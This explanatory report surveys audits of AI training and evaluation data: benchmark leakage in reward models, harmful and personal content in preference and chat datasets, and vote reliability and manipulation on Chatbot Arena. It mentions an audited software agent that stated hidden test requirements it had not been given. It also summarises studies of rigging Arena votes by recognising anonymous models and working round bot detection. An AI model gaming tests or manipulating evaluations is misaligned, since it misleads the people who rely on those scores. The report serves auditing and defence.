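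RewardBench 2 is also relevant to Wang's suspicions about the V2 series. The "40M" model scored 86.5 on it, ahead of the previous best of 82.1 in Skywork's comparison. The benchmark had been public for only about a month when the V2 paper appeared, so its questions had little time to enter the training data. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain all of the model's success, even if it helped on JudgeBench.

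Malik and colleagues published the RewardBench 2 questions, so future training sets may include them. Wang proposes that some benchmarks keep their data private, although outsiders then couldn't check the questions or labels for mistakes. Lambert responded to the Skywork leak by marking the affected models on the leaderboard. Wang warns that this gives developers a reason to hide their training data, since only those who disclose it can have their models marked.

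### Leaks in newer base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that leakage has recently become worse. It describes a test in which four public base models, not yet trained for chat or on preferences, were given a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and continued the text. Some wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, complete with options and answers. The paper also cites audits of a software agent that stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23% of its attempts, which its predecessor had never done.

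Base models that can reproduce benchmark questions are a particular risk for datasets like Magpie. A developer could build such a dataset without copying anything from a benchmark and still end up with benchmark questions in it. In that case, searching the finished prompts is more reliable than checking a list of sources.

The paper proposes an adjusted score that counts every leaked question as wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including nine of the 10 that had leaked. Its adjusted score is 71%. This is a cautious estimate, since the model might have answered some of the nine correctly without the leak. Leaving out the leaked questions would give 71 out of 90, or 79%.

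False matches can badly distort the adjusted score. If a reward model got 94% of RewardBench's questions right and was equally accurate on matched and unmatched questions, counting all 673 of Lambert's matches as leaks would lower its score to about 73%. Many of the 21 points lost could be due to matches on ordinary phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

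## Finding harmful and personal content

An auditor searching for harmful and personal content first has to decide what to look for and what to do with it. Auditors can find leaked test questions by comparing a dataset with known benchmarks, but there is no equivalent list of threats, private phone numbers or accounts of an illness.

| What the auditor finds | How it got there | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
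| Harmful text collected on purpose | workers provoked it for safety training | keep it, label it and warn readers |
| Harmful text that nobody planned to collect | users typed it, or a model wrote it | label it, and correct or remove rows that reward it |
| Personal details | users typed or pasted them, or a model produced them | mask or delete them wherever they appear |

A preference pair can teach a useful lesson about privacy and also contain personal information. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces an HH-RLHF pair in which a user asks for a named executive's home address and then for a phone number. The chosen answer says that the information isn't available. The rejected one gives a number, which the paper replaces with a placeholder. Deleting the pair would remove the lesson, while leaving it unchanged might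 expose a real number, unless the model invented it. Masking the number avoids both problems.

Masking personal details probably does little harm to training. Skywork AI removed or replaced these details in some of its newer preference pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its reward models still picked the right answer almost every time. The models had probably seen the original pairs in training, though, so this doesn't show how well a model would learn from masked pairs alone.

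### Harmful text collected on purpose

Anthropic published transcripts of 38,961 red-team attacks in the same online repository as HH-RLHF's preference pairs. In the datasheet of *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic warns that the transcripts contain discriminatory language and discussions of abuse, violence and self-harm, and asks people to read them only within their own tolerance for risk. The datasheet covers only the transcripts, so an auditor can't assume that Anthropic cleaned both datasets the same way.

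Anthropic also listed the risks and benefits of publishing the transcripts. Someone could deliberately use them to train a harmful model, and reading them could upset people. But other researchers could use the attacks to build safer systems, and few academic groups could afford to collect similar data, since the workers alone had cost at least $60,000. Anthropic decided that the benefits were greater, but acknowledged that it had made the decision largely on its own and might have missed the views of outside experts and the public.

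Deleting all the harmful text from a safety dataset would defeat its purpose, because training a reward model requires both good and bad answers. It also requires harmful requests, because a refusal is a good answer only when the request warrants one.

Where the harmful text appears matters more. Liu and colleagues treat it as a fault only in the chosen answer, not in the prompt or the rejected answer. They cite earlier research in which a small amount of toxic training data made a model toxic again. Under this rule, the concern in HH-RLHF is the 43.7% of chosen harmlessness conversations that the McGill and Mila researchers judged harmful, not the far larger number of unpleasant prompts. A scan that reports one figure for whole rows can't make this distinction, so an auditor should count prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers separately.

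Harmful text is also useful for building tools that detect it. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on about 5,000 flagged messages, 1,000 normal ones and some general conversations. They tested it on 110 messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation tool had failed to flag. Training raised the model's F1 score from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

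### Harmful text that nobody planned to collect

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* contrasts safety datasets, whose makers include harmful text on purpose, with text scraped from the web, which may contain it by accident. Conversations from public chatbot sites fall in between, because the operators don't ask for harmful requests but can expect some.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that visitors had on LMSYS's demonstration site and Chatbot Arena between April and August 2023. Some come from Arena battles, but the dataset has no votes, so it isn't a preference dataset. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the million conversations, or 5%. Sexual content was the most common category (33,968 conversations), followed by harassment (21,167), violence (9,499), hate (3,591) and self-harm (863). Some conversations fell into several categories.

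Zheng and colleagues expect the true share to be higher because they found many harmful conversations that the tool missed. A newer version of the tool scored only 0.36 on their 110-message test. They chose those messages from the earlier version's mistakes, so the test was unusually hard and doesn't measure how much harmful text the tool misses overall.

The 5% figure also wouldn't apply to the Arena's vote releases. Nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with one model, Vicuna-13B, and the tool flagged a user's message in only 3% of those, compared with 23% for the larger Vicuna-33B. The vote releases have a different mix of models and a different type of chat, and there appears to be no published audit of harmful text in them. They should be audited because Arena voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, which would put harmful text on the chosen side of the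 pair.

For comparison, WildChat is a collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's models. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the project, warns that the chat service's anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration. WildChat's largest release comes in two versions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the smaller version has 3.2 million conversations and omits 1.54 million toxic ones that are in the full version. Anyone can download the smaller version without approval, according to *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). Having two versions lets safety researchers study the toxic conversations while other users download the data without them.

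The toxicity filter used to make the smaller version lets through many sexually explicit prompts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people revise requests for stories, ran its own classifier for sexually explicit content on 2.56 million English prompts from WildChat. It labelled 8.5% of all the prompts explicit, and 3.3% of the 1.7 million that WildChat had marked as non-toxic. So about 56,000 of the roughly 218,000 prompts labelled explicit, or about a quarter, passed the toxicity filter. Some of these may not have been toxic by WildChat's definition.

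Different tools can also flag very different shares of the same text. *sharetrawl* is a collection of chatbot conversations that people must request access to. Its makers ran two open classifiers on the same 1.99 million turns, and Detoxify flagged 1.69% while Llama Guard flagged 4.80%. The tools define harm differently and use different cut-offs, so neither figure is simply the right one. An auditor who reports a rate should name the tool, its version and the cut-off.

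Illegal content is a separate question, because a request for help with a crime can be harmful but legal to possess. The best-known case is LAION-5B, an image collection that its makers took offline after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. No audit appears to have reported such material in the main preference datasets, but none appears to have searched for it systematically. Anyone who finds something that may be illegal to possess should avoid copying or sharing it and get legal advice on how to report it.

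### Personal details in real conversations

*WildFeedback* (2024), a preference dataset built from WildChat, describes how WildChat's makers tried to remove personal details before releasing the data. They searched for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in about ten languages, using custom rules, a language-processing tool and Microsoft's Presidio software. They also replaced each user's IP address with a code.

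*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) checked for personal details that remained after a first round of removal. It ran a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service, on 5,000 English conversations, one per coded IP address, and found some kind of personal detail in more than 70% of users' queries. This figure may overstate how much private information remained, because most of the matches were names of people and organizations. Many of the names came from requests for stories, and a detector can't distinguish invented characters from real people.

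The researchers checked the matches by hand, and the results varied greatly by type.

| Azure's label | What the manual check found |
|---|---|
| Email, street and IP addresses | the rarest types, but almost all correct, many belonging to real people |
| International bank account numbers | none correct, though most were access keys for online services |
| Passport numbers | too many errors to use, though one was real |
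| Web addresses | many were fragments of computer code |

Deleting everything the detector flagged would remove a large share of the harmless stories and code, but ignoring all matches in its unreliable categories would have left a passport number online. The rare categories have few enough matches for people to read them all.

Few of the matches in a search for access keys can be real. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched WildChat's conversations about code for text that looked like a key. Pattern matching found 1,380 conversations, a classifier cut these to 209 by removing likely placeholders, and a manual check confirmed 111, or 8% of the original matches. The manual check covered only the final 209, so it would have missed any real keys among the 1,171 that the classifier discarded. Users had supplied the keys in 84 of the 111 conversations, but many were repeats, and only 34 were distinct.

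### Why pattern matching misses personal stories

Pattern matching can find phone numbers and email addresses, but it can miss a description of a divorce, a drug habit or a dispute with an employer, which may reveal much more. Mireshghallah and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics. In almost 15% of queries, it found one that standard detectors wouldn't cover. They read 20 examples of each topic and judged 87% of GPT-4's labels correct on average, after dropping one unreliable topic. They didn't measure how many cases it missed.

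*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) selected 166 turns in which users disclosed personal matters without direct identifiers, starting from 40,000 turns in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The selection process also removed sexual and non-English text, so the count doesn't estimate how common such disclosures are. The examples do show that these disclosures remain in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose makers describe only a "best effort" to remove conversations with personal details.

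Linking one user's conversations can also reveal who they are. A town in one chat and a rare illness in another might identify someone when neither would alone. WildChat includes the coded IP address and the user's country and state, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these to group conversations that may have come from the same person. Text alone can also provide a link. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 94.2% of the prompts that revised an earlier one were in a different conversation from it. An auditor should therefore read several conversations from the same user together, and ask whether the dataset needs to include user codes, locations and exact times.

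### What is known about the preference datasets

There is much less evidence for preference data than for WildChat. In Anthropic's red-team transcripts, the researchers found a group of 916 attacks that tried to obtain personal details. They wrote a pattern to find phone numbers, email addresses, identity numbers, birth dates and street addresses, and removed every match from the public release. The pattern also matched some disguised details, such as phone numbers with the letter O in place of a zero. But it relied on a US state abbreviation and a five-digit postcode to find street addresses, so it would miss most addresses outside the US.

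Anthropic read a sample of the matches and found that some of the addresses the model had given did not exist. Other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to check, so Anthropic removed those as well. It warns that some personal details may remain. The HH-RLHF example with the executive shows that at least one request for contact details is still in the preference pairs.

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 both use prompts from ShareGPT. Mireshghallah and colleagues also scanned 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, and most contained some detected personal detail, in proportions similar to WildChat. Wang and colleagues told the HelpSteer2 annotators to skip prompts containing personal details, but not to count requests to impersonate a famous or imaginary person, which avoids one common kind of false alarm. There appears to be no published count of the personal details the annotators missed,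 or of those in UltraFeedback.

The developer Skywork AI ran the largest scan of preference data, on its own newer collection, SynPref-40M. A language model read every prompt and both answers, flagged about 28,000 samples, or 0.07% of the collection, and scored each flagged sample from 0 to 3 for sensitivity. Almost 18,000 scored 0, meaning minimal concern, and about 10,000, or 0.025% of the collection, scored higher. Skywork AI describes most of the details as indirect identifiers in artificial contexts.

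This rate is thousands of times lower than the one for WildChat, but the two scans counted different things. Azure's detector flagged any name or organization, while Skywork AI's model flagged only details it classified as sensitive enough to remove. A collection with many machine-written prompts should also contain fewer real people's details. The number of sensitive details the model missed is unknown without a human check of unflagged samples.

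There seems to be no published measurement of harmful or personal content in the Arena's vote releases. LMSYS-Chat-1M suggests that the conversations in them will include personal stories, but gives no count.

### Scanning, checking and removing

An auditor can begin with several automatic scans, because no single tool covers everything. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents, used Presidio to find personal details and TruffleHog to find passwords and access keys. The auditor can then use a language model to search for personal stories and harmful text. Newer detectors help, but *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) advises against relying solely on the detector it introduces.

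Running these tools on the auditor's own computers is safer, since using an online service would send the private text to another company. Auditors also need to count refusals separately. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to classify harmful messages, it refused nearly every time and scored zero. Counting those refusals as "nothing found" would have made the data look clean.

As with relabelled pairs, people should then check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged text. If reviewers read *n* random conversations and find no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 conversations, that is 1%, or up to 1,400 conversations in a release the size of the Arena's 140,000 votes.

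Reviewers will also disagree about harm, so difficult cases need more than one reviewer. When three people judged how successful Anthropic's red-team attacks were, their agreement was at best 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

The remedy depends on the content. Masking suits phone numbers and keys, but a personal story may stay recognizable after every name is removed, so deleting the whole conversation is safer. Restricted access suits harmful text that safety researchers need, but it protects personal details poorly because every approved reader can still see them.

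No scan finds everything, so a dataset also needs a contact address for deletion requests. WildChat's makers remove data when users ask. They also removed more personal details after Mireshghallah and colleagues reported their findings, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). People who never used the chatbot should also be able to request deletion, because users paste in emails and messages from others. WildChat's users agreed twice to the release of their conversations, but the colleagues and relatives they wrote about did not. Researchers who build on a dataset can help by publishing only conversation IDs and their own labels, as planned in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*. Readers then have to get the text from the current official version, which leaves out deleted conversations. It is harder to remove those conversations from copies that people have already downloaded.

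### Protecting the people who read the data

Checking for harmful content by hand requires someone to read the worst material. Anthropic's review tool had a preview that let reviewers see a little of a harmful conversation and skip the rest. The company used a small group of freelancers, who could talk to each other and to the researchers in a shared chat, and surveyed them about their well-being after ten tasks. The freelancers reported few negative emotions, but the survey was optional, and anyone who found the work distressing may have left before completing it. The datasheet also suggests time limits and breaks for anyone who reads the transcripts at length.

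Auditors can read less by sampling conversations and grouping near-identical ones. They can also avoid spreading the material in their own reports. Changing the names in a quotation is not enough when the dataset is public, because a reader can search for the remaining words and find the original. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* paraphrases its examples and leaves out the more disturbing ones.

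## Checking the votes behind a crowd leaderboard

Style control adjusts Arena scores for length and formatting, but it doesn't check whether the votes are reliable. Some voters may be careless, miss factual errors or deliberately favour one model. This matters most at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are so close that a small number of votes can change the order.

### What a 10-point lead means

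Arena scores use the same scale as chess ratings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula that turns two scores, R_A and R_B, into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where one point of reward equals about 174 Arena points. If A leads by 10 points, the exponent is −10/400, or −0.025. Since 10^−0.025 is about 0.944, A's chance of winning is 1/1.944, or 51.4%. In 1,000 battles between the two models without ties, A should win about 514, so switching 14 votes to B would erase its lead.

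Confirming such a small lead takes far more votes. Bringing the 95% margin on the win rate down to 1.4 percentage points would take more than 4,500 battles between the two models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model joins the leaderboard when its rating stabilizes, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. With 1,000 votes, the margin is about 3 percentage points, or roughly 22 Arena points.

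The leading models are much closer than that. In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 (±4). With a two-point lead, the first model would win 50.3% of battles against the second. The top ten all scored above 1,492, so the first would beat the tenth only about 52% of the time.

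### Removing a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures how few votes can decide first place. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to one model's lead over another, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the leader.

| Ranking | Judge | Removed | Total | Share |
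|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | game results | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | visitors | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | visitors | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
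| MT-Bench | experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to the 43rd-ranked model and one to the 45th. Unexpected losses like these affect a score more than a loss to a close rival. The paper is inconsistent about which of two GPT-4 versions originally ranked first, but removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have risen from second to first.

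This is a worst-case test. Removing two random votes would almost never change the leader, and the result doesn't show that the two voters were wrong. In the basketball row, removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes first place, even though nobody doubts the results of those games. A ranking can be this sensitive just because the top two are nearly tied.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert judges and carefully written questions. The benchmark also has only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain part of the difference. The test can check about 50,000 votes in less than three minutes on a laptop, so it is practical for most audits. It can miss smaller sets of decisive votes, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile.

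### Careless votes

Visitors use the Arena partly for free access to AI models, and nothing rewards them for voting carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some votes in a released set of about 55,000 with random ones and checked how the ranks of three models changed.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
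|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

Random votes don't favour any model. If a model wins 70% of careful votes and 10% of all votes are random, its win rate falls to 68% (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50%). Every lead shrinks in the same way, so the ranking should mostly stay the same. One model rose five places and another fell five, probably by chance, because they were closely ranked. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so their scores were already imprecise. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

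As with relabelled pairs, disagreement isn't a reliable sign of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, with no time limit. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People who disagree about single answers often agree more about which models are better overall, so an auditor could instead compare each frequent voter's ranking of the models with everyone else's.

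There is also some evidence that voters have not become less attentive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. If voters had been paying less attention, that share should have drifted towards 50%.

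Voters therefore seem to have become harder to please without getting worse at telling models apart. They may still have been inattentive throughout, and the data ends more than two years ago. The change matters when combining Arena releases from different years, because "both are bad" meant something different in 2024 than in 2023. Choices between two answers are easier to compare across years.

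### Whether voters notice factual errors

A voter can read both answers and still pick the false one. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation that competes with the Arena's, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

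The two examples are convincing, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. If reviewers could only choose between the two answers, 52% disagreement is about what random guessing would produce. If they could also choose a tie or "both bad", random guessing would produce 75% disagreement, so the votes and the reviewers would agree much more than by chance. Surge doesn't explain which options it used, how it picked the 500 votes or how many people read each one. It also treats its own reviewers' judgement as correct, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it has its own expert-graded leaderboard, Antidote.

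Surge also criticizes the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the Arena. When asked the time, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. This example shows an irritating style, but not how often voters missed a mistake. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles in April 2025, after people questioned its high rank, and these are a better way to check how often that happened.

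An auditor could select battles whose questions have a verifiable answer and ask reviewers to check both replies without seeing the votes or the models' names. The auditor would then keep only the battles in which exactly one reply contains a serious error. If voters chose the reply with the error in 30 of 100 such battles, their error rate would be 30%, with a margin of about 9 percentage points. This rate would apply only to Maverick's battles, so a general estimate would need a random sample from the wider vote releases.

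Style control can't correct for votes that reward false claims, because its formula contains no information about whether an answer is true. Surge dismisses such corrections as "alchemy", which is a fair objection here but too strong for questions of taste, where a popular answer may be the better one.

### Simulations of dishonest voting

Researchers have mainly studied manipulation by adding dishonest votes to copies of the Arena's records. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which involved the Arena's developers, used 1.7 million votes, as did Min and colleagues. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a newer set of about 100,000. The models are anonymous, but these studies and one by Zhao and colleagues all found that it is often possible to recognize a model from its answers.

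| Study | Existing votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | about 55,000 | three models rose 4 to 11 places when 10% of votes were dishonest |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | 696 votes moved the second model to first place; 3,127 moved the fifth to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 votes raised models by about 10 places on average |
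| Fleisig and colleagues | about 100,000 | up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places |

The studies count votes differently. The 696 votes in the second row required about 45,000 interactions with the site, because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of battles. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote. Their abstract refers to "only hundreds" of votes, but the average gain of about 10 places took 20,000 votes.

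Min and colleagues also found that votes on battles between other models could change the ranking of the model they wanted to promote. Bradley-Terry calculates all the scores together, so lowering a rival's score can help a model that wasn't in the battle. An operator who watches only battles involving a suspiciously successful model could miss much of the manipulation.

Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that moving a model up two or three places usually took under 2% of all votes, or fewer than 2,000 in their data. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. The Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same share would be up to 100,000. Its smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate.

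All these results assume that the dishonest votes count. The Arena may block or discard such votes, so a simulation can measure how sensitive the formula is to them but not how easily someone could change the live ranking.

### Evidence of real manipulation

There appears to be no publicly proven case of dishonest votes changing the Arena's ranking. At least one person has claimed online to have done it for profit, but the claim is unproven. In January 2025, the Arena stated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it knew of no attempts. This doesn't show that none occurred, since successful manipulation might go unnoticed.

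The closest thing to a public test on the live site is a small one that Zhao and colleagues ran in October 2024. They sent 100 automated queries and submitted votes despite the Arena's bot detection, choosing a tie every time to avoid favouring a model. The test showed that a program could submit votes, but not that the Arena later included them in its scores.

The motive to manipulate votes has grown since then. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued the Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026. AI companies can use a high rank in their publicity, and people with no connection to them can profit by betting on the rankings. According to Castle's *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a market on the betting site Polymarket will pay out based on which company leads the Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31,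 2026.

Castle sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, and it doesn't report a proven campaign against the Arena. It gives an example from music, in which Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song and moved it from first to fourth in its chart, but a betting site had already paid out on the original position. Nobody has publicly proved that the streams were connected to the bets. Bets on a leaderboard could also be paid out on a false ranking if the false votes were removed a day too late.

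### Making manipulation more expensive

By January 2025, the Arena already had bot detection, limits on how often people could vote and checks for suspicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. It was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* compares these defences with a formula for an attacker's costs:

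total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions needed, m is the number allowed per account, and ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts needed, rounded up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action and the one-off cost of learning to recognize the target model. The researchers estimate the last cost at about $440, which would be nearly the whole expense on a site with no defences.

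Logins raise the price of an account, and voting limits increase the number of accounts needed. With a limit of 100 actions per account, the 45,000 interactions in the earlier example would take 450 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, or roughly $99,000 in total. That measure would work less well against a developer that could recognize its own model another way. Requiring logins may also lead some honest visitors to leave or ask different questions.

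### Finding suspicious voters

An operator can also look for voters whose choices are unusual. The same study does this with a likelihood test, which calculates how probable a person's votes would be for an ordinary voter and compares the result with simulated ordinary voters. The test flags a person if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters look at least as unusual. At that threshold, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

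The test catches someone who votes randomly whenever the favoured model is absent, but it can miss someone who follows the public ranking in those battles. The researchers therefore tried adding a little noise to the published scores, which made voters who followed them easier to detect. More noise improved detection but made the public ranking less accurate. Because the top two models were only two points apart, even a little noise could reverse their order.

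Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had a high chance of winning. With a cut-off of 70%, their two most effective strategies for raising a model's rank still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the weakest filter. The filter would also discard many honest votes. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the other 25% of results are legitimate, and removing them would make the stronger model appear to win every time. The filter targets votes like the two surprising defeats that decided first place in the study by Huang and colleagues.

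A filter can't catch manipulation in which every vote is honest. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding prompts that a model handles well, such as those in a particular language, could raise that model's rank by up to 15 places. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. This limits the effect of a surge of prompts in one language, but the operator then has to decide how much Hungarian or mathematics should count.

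### What outsiders can check

Outside auditors can run some checks on the vote log that LMSYS released in August 2024. Chen and colleagues describe it as almost 1.8 million battles, with the time of each vote and a code for each voter based on their network address. Auditors can look for bursts of votes, voters who almost always favour one company, and ranks that change when the most active voters are left out. The code identifies voters only roughly, because people in one office may share an address and one person may use several.

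That log contains no prompts or answers, so an auditor looking for factual errors or repeated prompts needs the separate conversation releases. The Arena's own staff can combine the log and the conversations with login records and the votes they rejected. They could help outsiders by publishing how many votes each defence removes and how the ranking would look with those votes included. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena tells model providers when testing begins and which alias their model will have. These notices are also worth checking because they may make dishonest voting easier.

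## Checking the rules of a crowd leaderboard

A leaderboard's operator decides which models take part, how often they appear and which scores become public, and these choices can affect the rankings even if every vote is honest and careful. The most detailed outside audit of the Arena's rules is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which 13 researchers published in April 2025. The operator, then called LMArena, disputed many of its claims but later changed some of its rules.

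Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the audit after Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles. When they asked the operator in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once. Readers can check many of the calculations against public data, which helps because Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome.

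### Finding models that have no public name

The researchers combined several sources, which together cover about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers.

| Source | Size | Used to study |
|---|---|---|
| Battle records, mostly public | about 2 million battles | changes in the prompts |
| Past versions of the leaderboard | 14,300 records | battles per model, removals |
| Automated visits to the site | 5,864 battles | unreleased models, how often models appear |
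| Prompts sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 prompts | repetition |

The operator's published data appears to leave out unreleased models, so the researchers had to look for them on the live site. From January to March 2025, their program started about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the scores.

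The researchers attributed 64 unreleased models to ten providers and could not identify another 14. Models don't always identify themselves correctly, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems said they were ChatGPT. One Amazon model usually did not identify itself and named Amazon only three times. A few of the models attributed to Meta gave only one usable reply.

The audit found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Cohere had four on the main leaderboard, all of which it had submitted for the audit. No academic lab had any.

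Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many as the site had room for. It argued that larger companies tested more models because they developed more. It also pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But at least four of Cohere's nine were part of the audit. The reply also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every provider to test multiple variants, so smaller developers may not have known before then that they could.

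The researchers never saw the private scores. Their evidence shows that Meta could have tested 27 models and published the highest scorer, but not that it chose its model this way.

### What choosing the best score adds

Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model with a true score of 1,200. Chance variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points, which is typical after about 1,200 votes. On average, the two scores will differ by about 11 points, so the higher one will be about 6 points above the true score. If the company publishes only the higher score, it gains those 6 points without improving the model.

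With more copies of a model, the highest score tends to be further above the true score. The average gain is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *N* is the number of copies. That maximum is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27.

| Identical copies tested | Gain with a standard error of 10 | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
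|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

A 20-point gain raises a model's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to only 53%, but in September 2026 fewer than 20 points separated first place from tenth.

The researchers and the leaderboard's operator disagree less about identical models than their argument suggests. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, the researchers calculate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that is somewhat too high. The exact calculation gives 14, and the operator's simulation gave about 11.

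The estimated gains are further apart for variants that really differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings, and 50 points from 20 variants in an appendix. Both figures remain in its later version. They can't come from the same assumptions, because the first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

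The operator's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It also argues that the simulation combines luck with real differences in quality, and that helping a company find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

A calculation with the researchers' own example supports much of this objection. Suppose a company tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The winner will score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena voters, and about 4 are luck.

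The ranking may be unfair despite the operator's argument. A company that submits one model competes against the best of another company's 50, so the weaker developer may rank higher. A model that is better at winning Arena votes may also be no better at other tasks.

### Two identical models on the live site

In March 2025, Cohere tested the effect by submitting two copies of its image model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

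Arena replied that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which were 27 points for the higher score of 1,069 and about 20 for the lower score of 1,052. The 17-point gap is well within what chance would produce, so the test doesn't show that Arena treated the copies differently. But it does illustrate the researchers' argument, because a company could have published only the higher score, which is about 8 points above the average of the two.

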